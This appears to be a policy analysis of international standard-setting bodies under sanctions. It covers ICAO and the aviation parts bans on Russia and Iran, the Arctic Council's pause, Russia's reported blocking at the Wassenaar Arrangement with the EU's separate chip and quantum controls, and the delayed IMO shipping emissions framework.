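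By Russia's count, its transport aircraft had 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–2024, compared with an average of 2.0 for ICAO's members. The Russian Federation presents this as proof that its supervision works, but two of the five years came before the sanctions, and the number of accidents is small. Russian airlines carry more than 110 million passengers a year, according to the Russian Federation (2025), which implies very roughly a million departures a year. A rate of 1.6 would then mean about eight accidents in five years. By the usual statistical test, a count of eight is consistent with a true rate between about 0.7 and 3.2 per million, so Russia's true rate could be well below or well above the average.

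Individual crashes are not much more informative. StratNews Global reported that an Antonov An-24 crashed in Russia's far east in July 2025, killing all 48 people on board. The aircraft was a Soviet design built in 1976, so the ban on Western parts is an unlikely cause. Sanctions may still have contributed indirectly, since they make such old aircraft harder to replace. No Russian airline seems to have had a fatal crash with a Boeing or Airbus between the invasion and September 2025. That is reassuring, but wear builds up over years, and a source quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia cites air safety in bid to lift international aviation sanctions* said much of this fleet was ageing.

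Airspace closures have affected more airlines than the parts ban has. At least 37 states have closed their airspace to Russian carriers, according to the Russian Federation's *Incompatibility of Unilateral Coercive Measures with the Provisions of the Convention* (2025). Russia says the restrictions have stopped international traffic over more than 50 million square kilometres. The territory of the 37 states covers only about half that area, so the figure probably includes Russian airspace, which Russia closed to their airlines in response. European flights to Asia can now take several hours longer, while airlines from China and other countries that have not imposed sanctions still use the shorter route across Russia.

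### Russia's position in ICAO

Russia lost its seat on the Council, which adopts the technical annexes, in October 2022, when it received 80 votes and needed 86. Ryan's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* reports that Russia tried again in September 2025 and received 87 votes, but the threshold had risen to 93. A Russian delegate asked for another vote, and the Assembly refused. Nearly half of the voting states supported Russia's return in 2025 despite the safety warning.

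Russia had another chance at a seat when the Council grew from 36 to 40 members. Governments agreed on the enlargement in 2016, but it needed ratification by 128 states, and Ecuador became the 128th only in 2026. CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026) dates the special session to 19 and 20 November. Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye won the new seats. Russia did not stand, and Ukraine's foreign minister credited pressure from Kyiv and its partners, according to UNN's *Russia did not even dare to run for the ICAO Council*. Russia may also have wanted to avoid a third public defeat.

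The Council has also ruled against Russia over the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. A missile hit the plane over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, which lets the Council decide disputes between members. They relied on Article 3 bis, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken this rule. This was the first such dispute it decided on its merits.

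Russia denies responsibility and withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. In September 2025 it appealed the Council's finding to the International Court of Justice, which does not appear to have given judgment yet. Russia thus rejected the finding but used the remedy that the Convention provides. The case adds little to the evidence on technical standards, since a ban on shooting down airliners is unrelated to how a country certifies its aircraft, though it gives governments another reason to vote against Russia in Council elections.

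### Iran's decades without parts

The United States has restricted aviation sales to Iran since the 1980s and imposed a comprehensive embargo in 1995. Iran cannot easily avoid the embargo by buying European aircraft, because US rules also cover foreign-made aircraft in which controlled American content makes up at least 10 per cent of the value. This includes virtually all commercial aircraft, according to *OFAC Suspends General License J-1 and Grounds Iran's Aviation Sector* (Epstein, Connor and colleagues, 2026).

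Iran and Cuba, which is also under a US embargo, raised the matter at the ICAO Assembly in 2004. The Assembly's economic commission could not resolve it and passed it to the President of the Council for quiet diplomacy. A team of experts then visited Iran in April 2005. Iran's *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo on the Civil Aviation* (2006) quotes their report at length. They found, among other things:

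- Washington had refused to let Boeing modify the struts that attach the engines on five 747 freighters of Saha Airlines. The report expected the airline to return them to service without the repair.
- The approach radars at Tehran and Shiraz were working on only one of their two channels, because Iran could not buy American parts.
- Some manufacturers did not send Iran their service bulletins, which tell airlines about faults and repairs.

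The report concluded that severe sanctions were "very detrimental to aviation safety" and called for safeguards to protect a minimum level of safety. Sources differ on whose conclusion this was. Iran said in its 2006 paper that ICAO had helped to find independent experts, but in *The Safety Deficiencies Arising out of the United States Sanctions* (2007) it attributed the findings to ICAO itself. Khanlari, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, says that Iran commissioned the report and Canadian researchers carried it out. The longest public quotations from the report come from Iran and from Iran Air's American lawyer. The specific findings are still credible because an engineer can check them, for example by testing whether a radar channel works, but the report is weak evidence that ICAO formally reached a verdict on US sanctions.

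Under an American rule on aircraft safety, OFAC could license exports of safety equipment to Iran case by case. The Sanction Law's *Aircraft Safety in Iran* cites this rule against the claim that sanctions are entirely to blame for Iranian crashes. In practice, licences were rare. In the Iran Times' *Boeing explains*, a Boeing spokesman says the company last received one for an Iranian airliner part in 2000, for the same kind of strut repair that Washington later refused to license for Saha. Washington may have refused because Saha belonged to the Iranian air force. Whalen, Iran Air's lawyer, says Washington also refused to license collision-warning equipment that it requires on American airliners.

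In 2014, during the nuclear negotiations, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, adopted a more favourable licensing policy. After the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, OFAC could license sales of whole aircraft, and Iran Air received three Airbus jets and 13 smaller ATR aircraft. The United States left the deal in 2018 and revoked that policy, but the older safety rule remained in force.

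On 8 September 2026 OFAC suspended that rule as well. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on 27 Iranian airlines, the only active ones it had not yet listed. OFAC would still consider safety requests individually, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Grounds Iranian Airlines with Sweeping Sanctions Action*. But two days later, OFAC announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that it would presume against granting Iranian licences, except in circumstances such as a risk to life.

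### Iran's safety record

NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that opposed the sanctions, counted more than 1,700 deaths in Iranian air accidents over roughly a decade. That total cannot measure the effect of the parts ban, because some crashes involved Soviet-designed aircraft that did not depend on American parts. An Ilyushin Il-76 crash killed 275 people in 2003, and a Tupolev Tu-154 crash killed 168 in 2009. The Ilyushin was also carrying members of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force. But Iran flew Tupolevs partly because it could not buy new Boeings, so sanctions may have raised the risk without causing a particular fault.

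Iran's government told ICAO that sanctions endangered passengers, but the head of its aviation authority said that an ICAO audit had put Iran above the world average on seven of eight measures, according to Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*. Both statements could be true, because ICAO's audits mainly assess a government's laws and supervision, and a country can do well on those even if its airlines can't buy the parts they need.

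Grounding the aircraft is then the safe choice, and Iranian airlines seem to have grounded many. A report described by Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the government, estimated in December 2025 that about 60 per cent of Iran's passenger aircraft were out of service and that the fleet was 28 years old on average. European safety experts still have doubts about the aircraft that remain in service. 24.hu reports that the EU bans Iran Aseman Airlines and allows Iran Air to use only certain types of aircraft. War damage will make later figures even harder to interpret. Iran Daily's *New US aviation sanctions show anger over Iran's fast recovery* quotes an Iranian member of parliament as saying that attacks in the 2026 war destroyed 10 passenger aircraft and damaged 50.

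### Do parts bans break the Chicago Convention?

Russia and Iran both argue, on much the same legal grounds, that a state may not withhold safety equipment to put pressure on another. They cite Article 4 of the Convention, in which states agree not to use civil aviation for purposes inconsistent with the treaty's aims. They also cite Article 44, which lists ICAO's aims, including safe and orderly growth and the avoidance of discrimination between members. Iran's *Protecting International Civil Aviation from the Effects of Unilateral Economic Sanctions* (2025) adds the preamble's reference to equality of opportunity and asks governments to exempt civil aviation from their sanctions.

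The text gives this argument only limited support. Article 44 sets goals for the organisation, and no article requires a country or company to sell parts. Calling a refusal to trade a "use" of civil aviation is also a stretch. By contrast, Article 18 plainly rules out two valid registrations. This difference helps explain why the Council condemned Russia's decree within months but left the American embargo to quiet diplomacy. Politics probably mattered too, since the United States and its allies have far more influence in ICAO than Iran.

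Governments that impose sanctions also defend them with factual arguments. The European Commission's statement on the 2022 Council decision, *Commission welcomes international condemnation of Russia for violation of aviation rules* (2022), accuses Moscow of breaking safety rules to get around sanctions. The US Treasury says Iran's Revolutionary Guards use commercial airlines to carry weapons and personnel. An airline can also ground an aircraft it cannot repair. On this view, a parts ban means fewer flights for the target country, and passengers are in danger only if the airline or its regulator lets an unsafe aircraft take off.

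That reply works better for a worn engine than for an airport radar, which foreign airlines also use. Lufthansa and Air France were among those flying to Iran when the experts examined the radars in 2005, and their passengers depended on the same equipment as Iranians. The same problem arises at cruising height, where modern rules allow aircraft to pass only 1,000 feet above one another. This is safe only if their altimeters are accurate, so an inaccurate altimeter on one aircraft also endangers aircraft from other countries. ICAO's regional agencies therefore regularly check the heights at which aircraft really fly. Iran's *Unilateral Decisions Effects on International Civil Aviation and Global Air Navigation Plan* reports that the lack of an OFAC licence disrupted these checks for Iranian aircraft.

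Governments can make exceptions for aviation safety without giving up sanctions. In July 2022 the EU amended its ban on technical assistance to Russian aviation so that experts could still share information needed for ICAO's work on technical standards. The US exception for risks to life could in principle cover radar parts and altimeter checks in Iran, but it is less clear whether it covers a routine replacement part that an airline orders before anything has gone wrong.

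According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Iran has protested to ICAO about the September 2026 sanctions and says it has also filed a complaint at the International Court of Justice. Flights to Dubai, Iranian airlines' most important regional destination, have stopped. The head of Tehran's main international airport said in late September that flights to about 30 foreign destinations were continuing.

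## The Arctic Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement after 2022

The Arctic Council and the Wassenaar Arrangement have no founding treaty, so neither could condemn Russia for breaking one, as ICAO could with the Chicago Convention. Eight governments created the Arctic Council in 1996 with a political declaration. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments keep common lists of goods for export control, began the same year on a similar basis. Both decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to both. After the invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council stopped meeting with Russia. All members of the Wassenaar Arrangement kept meeting, but Russia reportedly blocked controls on new technologies.

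Neither the Arctic Council nor the Wassenaar Arrangement is a standards body in the usual sense. The Arctic Council mainly monitors the region and publishes assessments, which other bodies may turn into rules. Wassenaar's control lists are closer to technical standards, since they define a controlled laser or battery by properties an engineer can measure.

### The pause at the Arctic Council

The Council's members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples also take part, but only the states make decisions. Experts in six working groups carry out the projects, and diplomats called Senior Arctic Officials supervise the groups. The founding declaration excludes military security from the Council's work.

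According to *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026), the Council's 2009 study of Arctic shipping led to a series of improvements in how governments manage shipping in the region. The eight member states also used the Council to negotiate three binding agreements, on search and rescue, oil spills and scientific cooperation. Balton chaired the Senior Arctic Officials from 2015 to 2017, and the paper argues for reviving the Council.

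Russia held the Arctic Council's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the other seven members announced that they were pausing their participation. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2022) condemned the invasion but also affirmed the Council's "enduring value". No state withdrew, and the seven did not expel Russia, as Global News noted at the time. The consensus rule gave them no means of doing so, but nothing obliged them to attend, so they could stop the Council's work by staying away.

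The full pause lasted about three months. In June 2022 the seven states announced, in the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*, that they would resume projects without direct Russian participation. These made up roughly 60 per cent of the total. Russia meanwhile continued its programme as chair. It held about 100 events, with delegates from countries such as China, India and Brazil in place of the absent members, according to Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026). For almost a year, two groups worked in the Council's name, but neither could make decisions for it.

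Norway took over as chair in May 2023 after discreet talks with Moscow, and direct contact with Russia then resumed in small steps. In August all eight states agreed that the working groups could take decisions in writing. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Geopolitics, Security, and Governance* calls this an "onerous process" that left little room for complex scientific questions. In February 2024 the eight states agreed to let the groups meet online, according to IASC's *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*. All six groups had met online by the end of that year, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman confirmed in Lokmat Times' *Russia resumes partial participation in Arctic Council* (2025). When Denmark became chair in May 2025, the Council approved 41 projects for the next two years and announced its first new projects since the invasion.

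### The Council in 2026

The recovery has not gone much further. The Norwegian Government's *The Arctic Council* records no ministerial meetings and no formal in-person meetings of Senior Arctic Officials since the invasion. The handovers of the chair to Norway and Denmark took place online. Russian experts take part in all six working groups, and a Russian official chairs the marine environment group.

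Kenneth Høegh, a Greenlander who chairs the Senior Arctic Officials for Denmark, meets the members separately because they cannot all meet together. *Kenneth Høegh's mission to keep the Arctic talking* (Thorsson, 2026) quotes him on the Council: "It's not back to what it used to be. But it's not dead either." In June 2026 Denmark completed three trial small-group consultations. Arctic Portal's *Arctic Council Tests New Consultation Model to Strengthen Cooperation Amid Ongoing Challenges* reports that these were the first joint discussions since 2022 to include senior officials, Indigenous leaders and working group chairs. Høegh's Danish colleague Torsten Kjølby Nielsen did not expect the Council to return to normal without a satisfactory end to the war.

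Russia complains about the Arctic Council but has not left it. In September 2026 Vladislav Maslennikov of the Russian foreign ministry called the Council "frozen" and said Russia was not seeking to replace it "at this stage", according to *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In November he conceded that all the Western members still wanted to preserve the Council, but warned that NATO's growing role in the Arctic could make it useless (Sputnik, *NATO's Arctic Push Could Turn Arctic Council Into 'Suitcase Without Handle'*, 2026).

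Russia has also used the little leverage it has. It stopped paying its share of the secretariat's costs in 2022, according to Balton and Haig, or in February 2024, according to Lincoln Daily News' *West, Russia manage limited cooperation in Arctic despite chill in ties*. In 2025 it blocked a Dutch proposal, supported by other members, for a workshop on search and rescue. It also left a similar forum for the Barents region in September 2023, so its continued membership of the Arctic Council is not certain.

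The United States has also strained the Council. In May 2025 it objected to any direct mention of climate change in the statement issued when Denmark took over the chair, although the Council has studied Arctic warming for decades. President Trump's wish to acquire Greenland has also put the United States in a territorial dispute with Denmark, another of the seven Western members. An end to the war in Ukraine therefore might not be enough to restore the Council to what it was before 2022.

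### What the pause cost

About 40 per cent of the Council's projects stopped in 2022 because they involved Russia directly. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many later restarted. The 41 current projects cannot reliably be compared with the "more than 130" that accounts of the Council often mention. Balton and Haig seem to use that figure for all the projects the Council has ever supported, while Kommersant gives it as the number under way before the boycott.

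The loss of Russian data may matter more than the number of projects. Russia has over half of the Arctic coastline. Balton and Haig say that gaps in data from Siberia and the seas to its north make it harder to tell when permafrost or sea ice might change abruptly. Satellites can fill only some of these gaps, because scientists need ground measurements to check the satellite data.

A 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change*, led by Efrén López-Blanco of Aarhus University, estimated how losing Russian stations affects monitoring of the Arctic on land. The team compared temperature, snow depth, vegetation and other conditions at the research stations in INTERACT, the largest network of its kind in the far north, with conditions across the whole Arctic. They then repeated the comparison without the Russian stations. The remaining stations represented the region much less well, and some of the resulting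 biases were as large as the changes that climate models expect by the end of the century. Scientists who rely only on the Western stations could therefore mistake these biases for real features of the Arctic climate.

The Arctic Council's pause does not fully explain this finding. INTERACT is a separate network, and Western researchers lost contact with Russian stations mainly because their governments and universities cut ties with Russian institutes. Even a full return to Council meetings would not restore those ties. Still, Balton and Haig judge that the Council had been the best route to Russian climate data. It is hard to see which other forum could negotiate access.

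Some of the difficulties come from meeting online. A meeting that spans the Arctic's time zones can last only a few hours before somebody has to work at night, and internet connections in remote communities often fail. Before the war, Senior Arctic Officials met two or three times a year to direct the working groups, and much of that work now falls to the chair and the heads of the groups.

The Council's project fund, which held mostly Russian money and paid to clean up pollution in the Russian Arctic, had already largely stopped working during the pandemic, before the invasion. Some of its Russian money is still frozen.

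### The Polar Code in the same waters

Ships in the Arctic must also follow the IMO's Polar Code, which has been in force since 2017. Much of the Code is binding because governments wrote it into the SOLAS and MARPOL conventions, while the rest is only recommended. A ship that falls under its safety rules needs a Polar Ship Certificate, which states how much ice the ship can handle. If the ship will sail in very cold air, its equipment must work at a temperature at least 10°C below the lowest average daily low for the area and season of the voyage. The Code also forbids ships to discharge oil or oily mixtures into Arctic waters.

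The Arctic states led the effort to adopt the Polar Code, and all eight belong to the IMO. They were still able to amend the Code after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In June 2023, before the Arctic Council had resumed even written work with Russia, the IMO's safety committee extended some of the Code's navigation and voyage-planning rules to larger fishing vessels, large private yachts and small cargo ships. The new rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

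Western diplomats negotiated rules for Arctic shipping with Russians in London while refusing to discuss Arctic conservation with them elsewhere. Balton and Haig find this inconsistent. They also point to the treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, whose ten parties, including Russia, have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021.

The different effects of a walkout in each body probably explain part of the difference. The IMO has well over 170 members and can decide by vote, so if seven states stayed away, the others, including Russia, would go on writing rules that affected the seven states' ships. At the Arctic Council, a walkout by seven of the eight members stopped the work and denied Russia a prestigious role as host. The seven also gave up little in the short term, because the Council had no binding rule due for a decision.

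Size and voting rules cannot be the whole explanation, since the fishing treaty also has few members. Its parties have legal duties to one another, including a ban on commercial fishing in the area until they understand the fish stocks better. These duties gave them a concrete reason to keep meeting, which was less clear in a forum that mainly publishes assessments.

Rule-making under the Polar Code has proved durable, but how well ships obey the Code is harder to judge. Russia certifies its own ships and controls access to the Northern Sea Route. European port inspectors now see few Russian ships, so they can rarely check the ships' polar certificates.

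### How the Wassenaar lists work

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the communist bloc through a committee called COCOM. By 1993 its 17 members wanted to help Russia gain access to the world market in high technology and began negotiating a successor, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. The Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia from the start. Ukraine and India are also members today, but China is not.

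Members keep one list of weapons and another of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. An item on the list is not banned. Exporters normally need a government licence to sell it abroad. The lists change in four stages:

1. A member proposes a new entry or a different threshold.
2. Technical specialists from the members discuss the wording in an Experts Group.
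3. The annual plenary in Vienna adopts the changes to which no member objects.
4. Each government puts the changes into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant individual licences.

The lists need regular revision because advanced products become ordinary. In November 2026, changes from the export control regimes took effect in EU law. They raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram and the general power limit for one class of industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes these and several other changes as a relaxation. If members could not agree on such changes, companies would need licences for products that no longer gave a military advantage, while newer and more dangerous products might be missing from the list.

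### What Russia reportedly blocked

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not publish records of who objected to what. A European Commission white paper from January 2024 referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which relies on a European Parliament research briefing, says directly that the EU added controls that Russia had blocked. It lists quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips.

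The public results of the plenaries fit this account. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members meeting on 3–4 December 2025 updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The statement lists no change on quantum computers or advanced chips, although many member governments had already put such items on their national lists. This omission is good evidence that at least one member objected, but it does not show that Russia did.

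Russia has a plain motive to oppose new Wassenaar entries. The EU's sanctions forbid companies to sell Russia anything on the EU's dual-use list, which copies those entries, so agreeing to a new one would widen the embargo on Russia. It might therefore object even to a control that its own experts considered sensible.

The deadlock also seems to affect membership. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* attributes Montenegro's exclusion to Russia. The European Commission says only that "one of the participating countries" blocked Albania's application.

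Yet Russia has not stopped the arrangement's work altogether. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that the war still affected all four main export control regimes in 2025 but that they continued to make "incremental updates" to their control lists. Wassenaar members also continued to exchange information on arms transfers. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's 30th anniversary year, and its outcome does not yet appear to be public.

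### Matching controls on quantum computers and chips

Governments that wanted stricter controls adopted them separately, in wording too similar to be a coincidence. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada all restricted exports of quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (the basic units of such a machine) and a sufficiently low error rate. In September 2024 the United States introduced similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. It also waived licence requirements for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave its allies a commercial reason to adopt such controls.

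National governments in the EU could act alone, but the Commission may add items to the common list only if they reflect commitments that member states have accepted under treaties or international regimes. If Wassenaar's members could not agree, the Commission had no collective commitment to copy. The EU's member states solved this problem by confirming on 23 May 2025 that they had accepted the additional controls themselves. Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) describes a later set of these commitments as ones that EU states accepted "as participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement", which means they used their membership to justify controls that Wassenaar had not adopted.

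The Commission put the items in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries in September 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that this was the Commission's first such step without international consensus since the invasion. A second group followed on 20 November 2026. It covers silicon carbide fibres, rotary encoders and gas turbine technology as well as more chips and chipmaking tools, so the coalition's differences with the common list now extend well beyond computing.

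The chip controls show how exact such a list has to be. The EU had already covered any chip with a "total processing performance", or TPP, of 6,000 or more. TPP is a measure of peak computing power. A company could stay below the limit by selling several smaller chips that a customer would then link together, so the 2026 rules add a test of performance density:

*PD* = *TPP* / *A*

where *A* is the chip's relevant area in square millimetres. A chip for data centres is now also on the list if its TPP is at least 1,600 but below 6,000 and its density is at least 5.92. Take a chip with a TPP of 3,000. If its relevant area is 500 square millimetres, its density is 6.0 and the exporter needs a licence. If the area is 600 square millimetres, the density is 5.0 and this entry does not cover it.

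The United States used the same figures of 1,600 and 5.92 in its October 2023 chip rules, which it wrote largely to slow China's progress in AI, but it set the upper TPP limit at 4,800 instead of 6,000. A large, less dense chip with a TPP of 5,000 could therefore fall under the American control but not the European one. A common list would have avoided these small differences.

Other countries have followed. Norway, which is outside the EU, writes the EU list into its own regulations. South Korea added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in September 2026. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, attributes these additions to the four international regimes. That attribution is hard to reconcile with the EU's account or the plenary's published results. Korea may have combined agreed updates with the coalition's additions, and Yulchon may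 not have distinguished between them.

According to WorldECR (2024), American and EU officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia from the arrangement or continue without it, an idea that analysts in Washington called "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. Excluding Russia would presumably need its own consent, and a new organisation might not attract members such as India, Türkiye and South Africa, which have not joined the sanctions on Russia. Those countries are still committed to controlling thousands of other products on the existing lists, and parallel national rules do not change that commitment.

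### Leaving a forum and blocking one

Western governments could work around Russia's objections at Wassenaar much more easily than they could replace its participation in the Arctic. Once experts have drafted a control list entry, any government can adopt it on its own. A few allied countries make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, so their controls matter even without Russia. In the Arctic, the other seven Arctic states needed measurements from Siberia, which they could not produce themselves.

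The two tactics also put different pressures on the states that used them. The seven Arctic states gave up meetings they valued and had to decide each year whether the protest was still worth that loss. They relaxed it several times while the war continued. Russia loses almost nothing by blocking decisions at Wassenaar, where it keeps its seat, receives information from other members and can object again at the next plenary. It has little reason to stop unless it wants something in return. A blocked forum may therefore stay blocked longer than an abandoned one stays abandoned, even though it appears to function better because its members still meet.

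Informality helped the Arctic states to act quickly and avoid an awkward legal argument. They broke no treaty by staying away, needed no vote and did not have to show that Russia had breached a particular rule. But a treaty would not necessarily have prevented a suspension. The marine science council in Buscemi's survey suspended Russia although its convention did not provide for this. The Arctic Council's consensus rule meant that the other states could not remove Russia permanently.

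It also made a partial revival easier. Officials moved from written decisions to online meetings and then to small-group consultations without amending a treaty or asking parliaments to ratify anything. Russia agreed to the steps that required its consent. But more than four years after the pause, ministers still do not meet, because the remaining obstacle is political and flexible procedures cannot remove it.

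Wassenaar's lack of a treaty mattered less than national governments' control over licensing. Every state had always issued its own licences and could be stricter than the common list. A treaty that set only minimum controls would have left states the same freedom. EU law tied the common list more closely to international commitments, so bypassing Wassenaar took longer there and required a creative reading of what counted as a commitment.

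## The shipping emissions rules delayed under threat of US sanctions

At the IMO, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a rule on ship pollution, so no government can block one alone, as Russia could block a new control at Wassenaar. The United States therefore had to change other governments' votes to stop a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. It threatened supporters of the charge with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and in October 2025 a narrow majority postponed the decision for a year. In December 2026 governments postponed it again.

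### How the Net-Zero Framework would work

Shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net zero by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework is the main rule they drafted to reach it. It would add a chapter to MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution, and set a fuel standard and a price on emissions (IMO, 2025). It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

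The standard limits a fuel's greenhouse gas intensity, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy. It counts emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. The starting point is 93.3 grams, the average for 2008. Each year has two limits, a looser "base target" and a stricter "direct compliance target". For 2028 they are 4 and 17 per cent below the starting point, and for 2035 they are 30 and 43 per cent below.

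What a ship owes depends on where its fuel falls:

- Below the stricter limit, it owes nothing and earns surplus units, which it can sell to another ship or keep for up to two years.
- Between the limits, it buys "remedial units" at $100 for each tonne of emissions above the stricter limit.
- Above the looser limit, it pays $100 for each tonne between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. It can cover the more expensive part with another ship's surplus units instead.

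The approved text fixes these prices only for 2028 to 2030. Take a ship that uses 400 million megajoules a year, or roughly 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, with an intensity of 95 grams. In 2028 the looser limit is 89.57 grams and the stricter one 77.44, so the ship pays about $1.3 million:

| Emissions | Excess per megajoule | Tonnes a year | Price per tonne | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the looser limit | 5.43 g | 2,173 | $380 | $826,000 |
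| Between the two limits | 12.13 g | 4,852 | $100 | $485,000 |
| Total | 17.56 g | 7,025 | | $1,311,000 |

The ship emits 38,000 tonnes in all, so the average price is only about $35 a tonne. Based on fuel prices in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), the ship would spend about $9.1 million a year on ordinary fuel oil at Singapore's October 2026 price, and the payment would add 14 per cent. Sustainable methanol would cost an extra $10.3 million, so in 2028 it would be much cheaper for the owner to keep burning oil and make the payment. By 2035 the tighter limits would raise the payment to about $5 million, if unit prices stayed the same.

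The charge alone would not make clean fuels competitive at first, so the framework also rewards ships that use them. Payments for remedial units go into a new Net-Zero Fund, which finances these rewards and helps developing countries decarbonise their shipping.

### The votes of April and October 2025

The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. EU countries, China and Brazil voted for it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil exporters voted against. Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a flat levy on all emissions. The United States had left the talks and did not vote. The IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025) lists the vote as approval "with a view to circulation", the stage before adoption, which was due at an extraordinary session in October.

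In August Washington warned that it would retaliate if the framework passed. On 10 October, four days before the session, the US secretaries of state, energy and transportation listed measures they were considering against states that supported it:

- investigations that could end in a ban on their ships from American ports
- tighter visa rules for ships' crews
- extra port fees on ships they owned, operated or registered
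- penalties in US government contracts
- sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven" climate policies

Only the last of these was a sanction on named people, but the port fees were a greater threat to a country with a large ship register. A shipowner can move a ship to another flag within weeks, so if the United States charged fees on Liberian or Panamanian ships, those registries could quickly lose their customers. The threat was credible because that same week the United States began charging special port fees on Chinese ships.

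The session ended without a vote on adoption. The United States tried to replace tacit acceptance with express acceptance, which would have let governments stop the rule by doing nothing. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and its motion passed. News reports put the result at 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, though IMO's announcement gives no figures. China, which had approved the draft in April, voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which had voted with the rest of the EU in April, abstained. Most Pacific island states shifted the other way, opposing the delay.

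The two votes are not quite comparable, because only parties to Annex VI can vote on amending it, while the whole committee can vote on a procedural matter such as an adjournment. By these figures, 103 governments took part in April and 127 in October, so some votes for delay came from states that had not voted in April.

### The 2026 negotiations

When the committee met again in late April 2026, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pressed it to remove the carbon price or weaken the fuel limits. The EU, Britain, Australia and Canada resisted, according to Biofuels Digest's *IMO Net-Zero Framework survives MEPC 84* (2026). DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 countries that spoke for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or substantially weaken it. These counts may be slightly off, since the IMO says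 nearly 100 delegations spoke, but support was far short of two-thirds either way.

Both sides could claim something from the result. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* that the framework remained the only agreed basis for talks. But governments could now submit new amendments to it, which the US State Department said opened the way to a version without a carbon price. Other delegations disputed that reading.

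China and Norway proposed more incentives for clean fuels, while Japan and several Middle Eastern countries wanted shipowners to be able to finance green projects directly (Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026)). A working group in November failed to agree on a text. Researchers at University College London (UCL) found that most states that spoke there still supported the two limits and a central fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). They also saw growing support for direct payments to projects.

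The committee began meeting on 30 November, with Friday 4 December reserved for the extraordinary session that would vote on adoption. On the opening morning, IMO reassigned the Friday to ordinary negotiations, which ruled out a vote. Arsenio Dominguez, IMO's Secretary-General, had told journalists he would rather avoid another divisive vote. He also pointed out that any substantive change to the text must circulate for six months before adoption.

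The week's talks produced a three-page outline but no legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing plenary approved the outline, but Dominguez told the meeting that it was "not agreed text". In practice, governments accepted it as a basis for more talks. The outline proposes a single limit that would later split into two, but doesn't say when or at what level. Ships above the limit could also comply by investing in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into the fund. If shipowners keep the returns on those investments, as the outline seems to allow, they could profit from missing their targets. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

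Arab News reported that IMO had delayed adoption until October 2027, which is the earliest realistic date but not a commitment. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), the committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a full session on 11–14 October, and the extraordinary session could resume the week after. Governments would have to approve any replacement text in April to adopt it in October.

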